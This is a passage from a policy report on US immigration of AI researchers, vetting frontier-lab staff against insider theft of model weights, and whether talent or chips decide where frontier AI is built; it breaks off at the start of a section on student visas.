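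There is some evidence for the complaint about pay. Employers must pay H-1B workers the going rate for the job, but the Labor Department sets four wage levels according to experience, and the lower two are below the local median. Daniel Costa and Ron Hira of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with trade-union ties, found that 60% of the H-1B jobs the department certified in 2019 were at those two levels. Some of these jobs were no doubt junior, but an employer who can classify a post as junior may be able to hire from abroad for less than most local people in the occupation earn. An employer who can recruit trained engineers from abroad also has less reason to train local ones.

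This argument is weak against frontier labs, which pay their leading researchers far more than almost any other employer would and account for few of the visas. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The wages of computer research scientists rose quickly in the late 2010s while companies were recruiting abroad, although they might have risen faster without the foreign recruits.

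A better version of the argument is about who should make the rules. AI companies want more foreign researchers because it helps them compete, and they can afford to lobby for it. Citizens may care more about entry-level jobs or how many people settle in the country, and they are entitled to have those wishes count even if some labs move more slowly. Someone who takes this view would object to IFP's plan to put AI jobs on Schedule A, because employers would no longer have to test whether a qualified American was available before sponsoring a green card. The administration has moved in the other direction and, according to Rahman, has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the programme that runs this test.

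Trump's supporters disagree about how far to restrict immigration. Rahman writes that technology companies defend the H-1B, which Trump has called "a great program", while immigration hard-liners want tighter limits. Supporters who mainly worry about wages could accept Neufeld's proposal to give visas to the best-paid applicants, which would leave fewer for low-paid workers and probably help AI companies. Those who want fewer immigrants could accept it only if the total number admitted also fell.

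### Banning access or admitting fewer people

Addressing worries about theft requires a rule about who can open which files, while addressing worries about jobs requires a rule about how many people may come to work and on what terms. The two rules would affect different people.

The security argument gives little reason to object to an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa who works on a chatbot's billing system and never sees a model's weights. A critic of the visa programme may still think an American should have her job. Conversely, cutting visas would not affect a Chinese researcher with a green card, but the coercion argument applies to him in full if he can copy model weights and his parents live in Beijing.

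Cutting visas could even make theft easier. If an American lab hires a researcher in an overseas office because she can't get a visa, she may work on the same models in a place where the FBI has less power to investigate. A ban on access could also disappoint people who want to protect American jobs, because it would open some research posts to Americans but let companies keep hiring as many foreign programmers for everything else.

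## The case for vetting people according to what they can access

A rule about who can open which files need not mention nationality. People who take the middle position would match the checks on each employee to the harm that person could do. Someone who designs the chatbot's menus would face little more than a check of identity and immigration status, while someone who could copy the model weights would have to answer questions about money, relatives and travel. Immigrants and people from long-established American families would face the same checks for the same access.

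Just Security sets out the fullest version of this position. It assumes that the damage insiders can do depends mostly on what they can access, and that few employees need access to the most dangerous things. The first assumption is hard to dispute. The second is fairly safe to assume for model weights but doubtful for algorithmic secrets, because researchers can't improve a training method without knowing it.

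### What goes into a technology control plan

Companies that make chips, aircraft and weapons have employed foreign engineers under technology control plans for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A Just Security article recommends that the government publish a version for AI labs, and most of the elements carry over easily.

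Management commitment should mean that a senior person is responsible for the plan and can refuse a research team's requests for access. Otherwise a team rushing to finish a training run will probably get whatever access it asks for. Physical security covers server rooms, screens and whiteboards, since a visitor could read a training method off a screen or whiteboard.

Information security needs the most adapting, because a model's answers can themselves be subject to export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of public models from four American developers by the Law Reform Institute, a research group. The testers asked plain questions without tricks, and every model gave information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test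 is better evidence of a legal problem than of a military one. But a lab's internal models may be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. The logs that Just Security recommends would help a lab notice a violation and report it to the government.

Personnel screening determines who may have which access. Training has to teach people that showing a colleague their laptop screen can count as an export. In a self-evaluation, the lab checks whether the plan works in practice, for instance whether people who have changed teams still have permissions from their old jobs.

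### Three depths of checking

The federal government already grades its national security jobs by how much damage the holder could do. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* requires the head of each agency to place every such job at one of three levels. Just Security proposes that labs grade their jobs similarly.

For most employees, a basic check of immigration status and watch lists would be enough, but even this check can matter. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the think tank RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, notes that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A lab can't learn much from a remote contractor's record unless it has confirmed the contractor's identity.

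A smaller group queries unreleased models or tests whether those models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab would review these people's foreign contacts. It would most closely vet the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards, requiring them to fill in a detailed questionnaire and checking them for as long as they had that access.

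A lab can reduce the number of people who need the deepest check by limiting who can freely read its model weights. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, points out that most uses of the weights don't require that access. Staff can instead run a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it.

### Which foreign ties count

The review of foreign contacts borrows a test from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and related data. The section covers foreign companies that receive American defence articles and employ people from third countries. Nationality alone does not bar these employees from access, but the company must either rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular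 travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Other conduct suggesting that an employee might pass on what they can access also counts.

If a lab copied this test word for word, the result would come close to the nationality ban the test is supposed to replace. Section 126.18 presumes that an employee with substantive contacts is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise, and a researcher who phones her mother in Chengdu every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. It makes more sense to treat such contacts as a reason to ask further questions, such as whether a relative works for the security services or whether the researcher owns property that officials could seize.

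For the few people with the most sensitive access, Just Security suggests adapting Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which federal officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects from drug use to the handling of protected information, and Just Security singles out three of them. Foreign influence covers relatives, friends or property abroad that might expose a person to pressure. Foreign preference covers conduct that favours another country over the United States. Financial vulnerability mostly covers debts and unexplained wealth.

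SEAD 4 also lists facts that can outweigh each concern, such as deep and long-standing ties to the United States, and requires officials to consider the whole person. Someone with parents in China can therefore be approved, though they have much more to explain. The standard would need rewriting for a lab's foreign staff, because the government designed it mainly for U.S. citizens. For example, a Chinese citizen who travels on a Chinese passport has not shown the kind of preference for China that should raise concern.

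### One researcher's path

Suppose a researcher called Lin Mei grew up in Chengdu, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and joined a lab in San Francisco on an H-1B visa. Her parents still live in Chengdu, and she visits them every spring.

In her first year, she works on software that sorts customer complaints. The lab confirms her identity and visa and searches the watch lists. Nothing she handles is controlled, so the lab needs no export licence. It records that she counts as a Chinese national under the export rules so that its systems can block her access to controlled code.

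In her second year, she moves to a team that tests an unreleased model on mathematics and programming, and the lab reviews her foreign contacts. It learns about her parents, her visits, a flat in her name and a former classmate at a Chinese AI company. She has done nothing wrong. A sensible reviewer would probably approve her, log her use of the model, and ask her to report any suspicious attempts to contact her and to leave her work laptop behind when she travels.

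Then her manager wants her to help test whether the model could assist someone making a chemical weapon. Export law now matters more than vetting. If the tests are likely to make the model reveal technology that the Commerce Department controls for export to China, the lab must get a licence before she can work on them. The application includes her CV, which officials check for signs that she might pass the technology on. If they approve it, they can require the lab to follow its technology control plan as a condition of the licence.

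If the model's answers might include technical data under the arms rules, applying for a licence is nearly pointless however well she does in vetting, because the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. The lab may not know in advance which set of rules an answer will fall under, and an expert can take hours to classify one piece of information. The practical solution is to keep her off tests designed to draw out weapons information and let her use the model for everything else.

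In her fourth year, a training run goes wrong and she is the best person to fix it, but the work seems to require access to the raw weights. The lab examines her finances, interviews people who know her and considers what officials in Chengdu could do to her parents. It may well refuse her access. If she can do most of the repair through an interface that prevents copying, with a colleague approving each step, a refusal does the lab little harm.

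If she later gets a green card, she can run the chemical weapons tests without a licence. A lab that considered only export law would then give her access at once, while a lab that vetted people according to what they can access would still ask about Chengdu.

By her second year, she may well know a lot about how the lab trains its models, although she has passed only the middle check. The lab could give the deepest check to everyone who knows its training methods, but that might include most of the research staff.

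### Security levels and the people inside them

Labs need to know which attackers they want to stop before deciding how strict to be. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels for protecting model weights, each corresponding to a stronger kind of attacker. Gekker and colleagues estimate how long labs would need to reach the top three levels.

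| Level | Attackers a lab at this level could probably stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs or rogue employees | About one year |
| SL4 | Highly sophisticated attackers | Two to three years |
| SL5 | The most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion | At least five years, with government help |

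Labs don't publish their security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If so, many labs might not yet reliably stop a dishonest employee acting alone, much less one backed by an intelligence agency.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier labs, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, sooner than Gekker and colleagues think possible. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), gives every job one of five "sensitivity levels". A job's level depends on what it gives access to, whereas RAND's levels measure a lab's defences. A lab at SL5 would therefore have staff at all five sensitivity levels.

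Staff at every sensitivity level would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure packet modeled on the federal government's clearance form but limited to sources a company can lawfully use. This is more than Just Security asks of ordinary staff. At the third level, employees would also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, the lab would interview them and their referees, and they would have to report travel in advance. At the fifth, people with custody of the weights would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the lab, and at least two of them would have to be present in any room where staff handle protected material. The lab would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

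Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the strongest states without government involvement. They also leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a large omission for companies whose research staff come largely from abroad.

Protecting ideas requires different measures. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal a lab's methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels. It recommends compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and whom staff may talk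 to.

Such rules would fall hardest on researchers with families abroad, even if they applied to everyone. A ban on travel to China for staff who know certain methods would stop Lin Mei from visiting her parents. It would protect her from officials who might detain or question her there, but she might prefer to work for a lab that let her make the trip. A lab may therefore lose foreign researchers because of its security rules, even if it excludes no one by nationality.

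### What employment law allows

The California law that Lyons objects to, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, applies when an employer uses an outside firm's report on someone's background. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy. The Act doesn't stop a lab from asking about foreign contacts, and Lin Mei's lab could put most of its questions to her directly. Monitoring staff after they start work is also difficult, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of it is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

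Federal law limits whom a lab can turn away. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or recent green-card holders because of their citizenship status. An H-1B holder like Lin Mei doesn't have this protection. The Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, including against non-citizens.

A lab therefore can't simply reserve its most sensitive jobs for citizens, and asking only its Chinese-born staff about their relatives would be legally risky. The safest course is to ask everyone in the same job the same questions. That fits the middle position, which bases its checks on the job. Some legal risk remains, because a question about relatives in China will mostly count against people of Chinese origin. Both laws make exceptions for federal security requirements, but a lab acting on its own can't rely on them.

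Just Security proposes that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in force for other jobs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also sees a need for exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The analogy is reasonable, but the nuclear exceptions came with a regulator that sets the rules and inspects the plants. No comparable regulator oversees how frontier labs vet their staff.

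### Washington's offer of help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. "Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include".

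This commitment is modest, since an agency could meet the October 3 deadline by sharing threat intelligence without vetting any employees. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) stresses that the partnerships are voluntary. It adds that the same memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company in such a dispute might hesitate to share staff files with the government.

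It isn't publicly clear whether any lab has received help with vetting, though other cooperation has gone ahead. In August, the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, although the agency's deputy director didn't name the companies involved. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on handling incidents that involve "super intelligence". Neither the programme nor the advice is about checking employees, but an agency that was vetting lab staff would have good reasons not to announce it. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still arguing in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, not a private business decision.

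The government could help in two ways. It could grant ordinary security clearances to more lab staff, but RAND explains that a clearance requires an agency sponsor and a job that needs classified information. Few people who train commercial models have such a job, and foreign nationals are ordinarily ineligible. The government could instead run tailored investigations, which Gekker and colleagues also describe. These would use parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance, and would be far more useful to labs with many foreign researchers. Nevo proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency develop such screening with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background investigations.

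### Cost and delay

Investigating even a few hundred people would cost little compared with what labs spend on chips and salaries. The greater harm would be to research. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can slow research, put off the best candidates and leave work dependent on too few people. If only four people may enter the room with the weights and two must always be present, work there stops whenever three of them are away.

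The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted had mixed views on the value of improved background checks. They ranked the checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important measures. Several of the measures they thought more important are technical, such as special hardware that makes model weights hard to copy. If that ranking is right, a lab should spend first on making theft difficult for everyone, then vet the few people who could still steal the weights.

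Nevo argues that labs spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and because a lab that spends heavily when others don't falls behind its rivals. A common minimum standard would reduce that disadvantage. It would also keep researchers who dislike vetting from avoiding it by moving to a laxer American lab, though they could still move abroad.

Vetting delays matter because sought-after researchers have other offers. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, federal agencies make preliminary decisions that let people start before their full investigation is complete. They also enrol most staff in continuous vetting, which routinely checks for new information. A lab could also let people start early by giving everyone work that needs only the basic check. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if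 the lab added other safeguards. That seems reasonable for most jobs but dangerous for those with custody of the model weights, because someone who joined to steal them might need only a day.

None of this shortens the wait for an export licence, which only the Commerce Department can do. Just Security responds that a good control plan limits the wait to a few jobs. But those jobs include testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the wait would delay some safety work.

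### Privacy

A clearance investigation covers finances, foreign travel, drug use, social media and patterns of mental health treatment. People who apply for government jobs accept this, but it is more troubling when the investigator also decides their pay and promotion. Employees might avoid seeing a therapist if they thought the lab would hold it against them. The lab's files would also be worth stealing, because a list of staff with debts or relatives in China would help a foreign recruiter choose whom to approach.

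Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would prevent managers from seeing employees' private information and would keep counterintelligence findings secret. But a researcher who lost access would not know why and could hardly correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Such mistakes are more likely when officials have transliterated Chinese names in different ways. An appeal to someone outside the lab who could see the whole file would make the process fairer, but it would require legislation or a formal agreement between the labs and the government.

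Foreign researchers may also fear what else the government would do with the information, since those on temporary visas need the same government's permission to stay. If an admission about a relative could affect a green-card application, people would have a reason to conceal the facts that vetting is meant to find. A firm rule against using vetting files in immigration decisions would help, though officials would resist it when a file revealed a spy.

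### Who checks the labs

Under a voluntary system, a lab decides which jobs are sensitive, whom to investigate and whether its own vetting was good enough. It has an interest in approving a brilliant researcher and in keeping quiet about an employee who stole something. Thiergart and colleagues face the same problem with secure rooms. Their draft lets a lab's own security chief certify the rooms, and they ask whether that gives any meaningful assurance.

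*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that labs report confidentially to regulators on their defences against insiders, since public reports would help thieves. It notes that leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service. Confidential reports would let officials compare labs and identify the weakest. CSET suggests a secure line through which employees could tell a government body when a company breaks its commitments, with legal protection for those who use it. Staff often know which rules their colleagues ignore, so the line might reveal more than the company's own reports.

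Both proposals need someone in government with the authority and expertise to act on the information. Partnerships with "willing" companies don't meet that need, because a lab with poor vetting has the most to hide and can decline to take part. If the government wants foreign researchers to keep working at frontier labs under this system, it will probably have to make some of the checks compulsory and inspect them.

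## Do researchers determine where frontier AI is built, or do chips and money?

If researchers follow chips and money, visa policy has much less effect on which country leads in AI. A frontier lab needs many thousands of chips, the electricity to run them and investors to pay for both, and skilled people may move to wherever labs can get these.

### Where the authors of leading papers work

Most of the evidence on where top researchers work comes from one conference, NeurIPS. MacroPolo, then the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, made the first count. It picked 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted in 2019 and used LinkedIn and personal and university websites to find where all 675 authors had taken their first degrees, gone to graduate school and found work. It treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin, as Carnegie's later count did, so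 someone who left Shanghai at 18 to study at Berkeley counted as American.

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) describes these authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. NeurIPS rejects about four in five papers. MacroPolo repeated the study for the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and that year's figures come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

| Top researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
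|---|---|---|---|
| Share working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figures are ranges because the publications disagree slightly. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts 42% of that year's researchers in the United States and 28% in China. Carnegie's newer study gives 46% and 27%, so changes of a few percentage points mean little.

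The distribution of top AI researchers has changed greatly since 2019. In 2020, when American politicians were proposing to refuse visas to Chinese graduate students in science and engineering, MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29% of its top researchers if all those of Chinese origin had to leave. If they all went home, the American share of the field would fall from 59% to about 42%, and China's would rise from 11% to about 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang report shares of about 42% and 28% for 2022, although no mass departure had taken place.

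China has risen because it educates a larger share of the world's top researchers than it did, and because a larger share of them work at home. People with Chinese first degrees who worked in China made up 0.46 × 0.57 ≈ 26% of top researchers in 2022 and 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39% in 2025. If they had been no more likely to stay than in 2022, the 2025 figure would have been 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 32%, so each cause explains about half of the increase.

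American visa rules have little influence over how many talented people Chinese universities teach. They may influence where those people go next, but so do jobs and pay in China. These two causes partly overlap, because someone who never finds a research post writes no papers, so the growth of Chinese graduate schools and labs affects both how many researchers China produces and where they work.

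The number of top researchers in a country can also grow while its share falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States rose by roughly 60% even as the American share fell. Some of that growth presumably reflects a looser meaning of "top". But a lab that wants to hire 500 good people needs to know how many there are, which can't be learned from the country's share alone. The United States also still gains researchers from abroad. In Carnegie's 2025 sample, it had 2,145 more researchers than had earned their first degrees there, while China had 1,729 fewer than had earned theirs in China.

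Other counts of the 2025 papers also show that China's role in AI research has become very large. The Economist found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS had begun their careers in China and that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) counted the institutions on every accepted paper, and the news site KrASIA reports from that data that Tsinghua University came first and Google second.

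The United States does better when selection is stricter. At the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading conference, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on papers presented as posters, and American ones for about 30%. Among the 4% of papers selected for talks, American institutions accounted for about 40% and Chinese ones for about 30%, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). If the organisers chose the talks well, China has more good researchers, but the United States still produces more of the very best work.

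### Did the Chinese researchers in America go home?

Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's sample, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. Sheehan, who had worked on the original study, looked them up again with Zhuang six years later. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. Among those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

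This is the best available evidence against the claim that America trains researchers who then leave for China. It covers a period when the pandemic cut travel and Chinese scientists faced visa delays and prosecutions that often collapsed. Even allowing for the small sample, the true figure was probably between 79% and 92%.

I would not rely heavily on Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, for two reasons. They classed institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher who had moved to an American company's office in Beijing would count as having stayed. Six years may also be too short to see who returns. According to China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, which uses the career histories of AI researchers with Chinese affiliations, those who train abroad and return typically do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. Many of the 100 were students in 2019 and have not reached that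 point. We can't tell from the Atlas what proportion return, because its sample leaves out those who settled abroad for good.

The follow-up also leaves out people who never came, since the 100 were already in America when the count began. Carnegie's data suggest that the larger change is among younger researchers who stay in China for their doctorates or first jobs. Several news reports in 2026, including *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), also described a growing flow of returnees. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary on the news site CNA, attributes this to founders who see better opportunities in China than in Silicon Valley.

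Some of those who leave matter far more than others. Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best models whose weights anyone can download. Many American start-ups now build products on them.

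The 10% loss was therefore larger than it sounds. But a visa might not have kept Yang. Sheehan and Zhuang say that reasons for going home vary and are often personal, and an ambitious founder might have gone back whatever his immigration status. Besides talent, Yang needed investors and chips to train Kimi.

Once labs like Moonshot exist, they attract other researchers. Damien Ma, who co-wrote Carnegie's 2026 study, said that China's "formidable" AI industry now draws researchers while the United States pushes them away, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them, as Stan reports. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because the supply of researchers probably also helped to create the newer labs. China's share of top researchers had already more than doubled by 2022,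 before Yang founded Moonshot.

### What conference papers miss about closed labs

Carnegie says NeurIPS authors are the people most likely to take AI to new frontiers. For a frontier lab, that is doubtful.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep many of their methods secret, so researchers who work on those methods can't submit them to conferences. If a Stanford professor leaves for Anthropic and stops publishing, she has far more influence on frontier AI, but she drops out of the count and the American share falls. Many of the 87 who stayed in America moved from universities to companies in the same period. Some still publish, but others may have dropped out of later counts this way.

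Frontier labs also rely on people who rarely publish at conferences. They keep training runs going for weeks on thousands of chips, prepare the data, and write the software that divides the work between machines. An engineer who has done this at the largest scale may never have written a paper. Meanwhile, NeurIPS accepts many papers on theory, medical images or small models that have little to do with frontier AI.

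These gaps probably make the United States look weaker than it is, because the most secretive labs are American and Chinese labs have been more willing to publish. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moonshot and another start-up, Z.ai, moved from partly open to more open strategies. Chinese authors are also younger. City AM reports that nearly half of China's researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West, so as a group they are less useful to a lab now and perhaps more useful in five years.

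Carnegie also changed its method in 2025. Earlier counts took a random sample and tracked down everyone in it, but the new one covers only the 40% of authors with full career histories on the conference's submission platform. If Chinese students fill in their profiles more carefully than senior staff at American companies, the count would be skewed towards China. Nobody outside the labs can correct for these problems, because no lab publishes where its researchers studied or what they work on.

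### DeepSeek's people and DeepSeek's chips

American organisations still produce more notable models than Chinese ones, and the best Chinese models trail by several months. China would now lead if the number of good researchers alone determined where frontier AI is built. If only chips mattered, we would expect a much wider gap, since the United States has tried since October 2022 to keep the most advanced chips out of China. The actual gap fits the view that researchers can make up for some missing chips but not all of them.

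People on both sides cite DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, Hoover Institution and Stanford, April 2025) traces the careers of the people who wrote the company's five main papers. Only 24% had ever had an American affiliation, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the country, so about 9% of all contributors had spent longer than a year there. Nearly all the contributors had studied or trained in China, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of the study.

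The Hoover figures contradict the claim in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* that DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China", and Yang Zhilin's career contradicts its claim that Chinese frontier AI comes from people who never left. The people with American experience also seem to have been unusually good. Johnston and Zegart found in their later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, that the 80 researchers with any American affiliation were the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. The data don't show whether they had learned something valuable in America or American universities had picked the best students.

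Johnston and Zegart also report that 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, and they treat this as a sign that America is failing to keep people. I don't think it can show that, because the sample consists of people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou, and most of them were bound to be in China. A similar study of OpenAI's authors would find most of the mobile ones in the United States. Measuring how many people America keeps requires starting with people who were in America, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

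The study does show that a Chinese company could build a very strong model with people whom American policy had hardly affected. Neither refusing them visas nor training fewer Chinese students in the United States would have stopped it. Poaching probably wouldn't have either, because China educates so many people of this kind.

DeepSeek's researchers got more out of their chips than others expected, but they still depended on good hardware. The V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, a chip that Nvidia, an American company, had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export rules. A hedge fund founded and financed DeepSeek.

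Jin and colleagues have evidence that Chinese researchers reacted to the chip shortage. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them with little computation. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also copied more open-source code for working with language models, and the increase was about twelve times that among projects associated with the United States. These are correlations, and Chinese companies would have wanted cheaper models anyway. But it makes sense that people who can't buy more chips work harder on using the ones they have, which takes them away from other work.

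### Countries with good researchers and no frontier lab

South Korea keeps 77% of the top researchers it educates, a higher share than China does, and its technical university KAIST ranks third among institutions in Carnegie's 2025 list. Singapore has two universities in the top 20. Neither country has a lab whose models match the best American or Chinese ones.

A shortage of researchers probably isn't what holds South Korea back. DeepSeek's "key team", the most consistent contributors to its papers, had 31 members, and South Korea must have 31 researchers that good. But it lacks a company willing to spend billions of dollars training a general-purpose model and able to earn the money back. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that American companies have a large advantage in chips and far more users around the world, and a Korean start-up begins with neither.

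Google DeepMind's history suggests the same thing. London had the founders and researchers, but the company became a frontier lab after Google bought it and supplied the money and computers. Europe has since done worse at retaining its researchers, keeping 60% by Carnegie's count, and two of its strongest universities, ETH Zurich and Oxford, have fallen out of the top ranks. India kept only about a fifth of its top researchers in 2022, up from almost none in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

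Money without the right people doesn't seem to be enough either. Meta had more chips and cash than nearly anyone when it made the enormous pay offer that Kraus mentions. It could have spent that money on more chips, so it evidently believed it was short of people.

Most likely, chips and money determine which countries can host a frontier lab, and researchers have more influence on how well those labs perform. Easier visas alone will probably not produce a frontier lab in South Korea or Britain. The United States already has the chips and the investors, but it could lose its lead if a large part of its research staff left. China is the only other country that could offer all of those people a comparable lab.

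### If AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing part of AI research, which could make scarce researchers either more valuable or less. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a Georgetown University workshop, that some observers expect AI research to become fully automated.

In a simple picture, researchers matter more as AI agents take over more of their work, until agents can do all of it. If a project needs 100 hours of work and agents can do 80 of them almost instantly, a researcher can finish it in 20 hours and do five projects in the time one used to take. She is worth five times as much to her lab, and the country loses five times as much by refusing her a visa. If agents can do 95 of the hours, she is worth 20 times as much. If they can do all 100, she adds nothing, and progress depends on the lab's models and chips.

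Researchers also need chips to run experiments. If each project needs a week on thousands of chips, a researcher will soon have a queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Her lab would then gain more from extra chips than from hiring a colleague who would add to the queue, even though AI can't yet do her job. Only researchers who could tell which ideas were worth testing would keep their value.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human work. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 for the median user and $1.75 million for the heavy ones, although OpenAI's own costs are lower.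 Few universities could give a researcher anything close to that. The same person will therefore achieve much more at a frontier lab than elsewhere, which makes a visa to join one more valuable than it was.

More machine labour has not always meant faster progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic and called AI's help in building its successors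 a major factor in recent gains.

The October report supports both sides of the argument about people and chips. Google DeepMind still needed researchers for most of the work. But it named computing power as a reason it did better than expected, and hiring more researchers would not have given it more computing power.

The effect of immigration policy depends heavily on how long a researcher takes to become useful. A lab can employ an experienced researcher as soon as she has permission to work, while people still direct the research. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032, and nobody can confidently predict what work frontier labs will have for new graduates by then. If automation moves quickly, visas for experienced researchers will affect which country leads far more than visas for students. If automation stalls, student visas will matter a great deal, because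 the American lead in 2019 rested largely on people who had come for graduate school.

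## How US visa rules apply at each stage of a researcher's career

An experienced researcher from abroad can join an American lab with a single work visa. A foreign student who hopes to work there needs a student visa, permission to work after graduating, a work visa and eventually a green card. Different officials decide on each, and since 2020 the government has changed or proposed changing the rules at every stage.

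Lin Mei, the fictional researcher from Chengdu, already had an H-1B when she joined her lab. Suppose instead that she is about to start her doctorate in Pittsburgh in 2027.

### Getting in as a student

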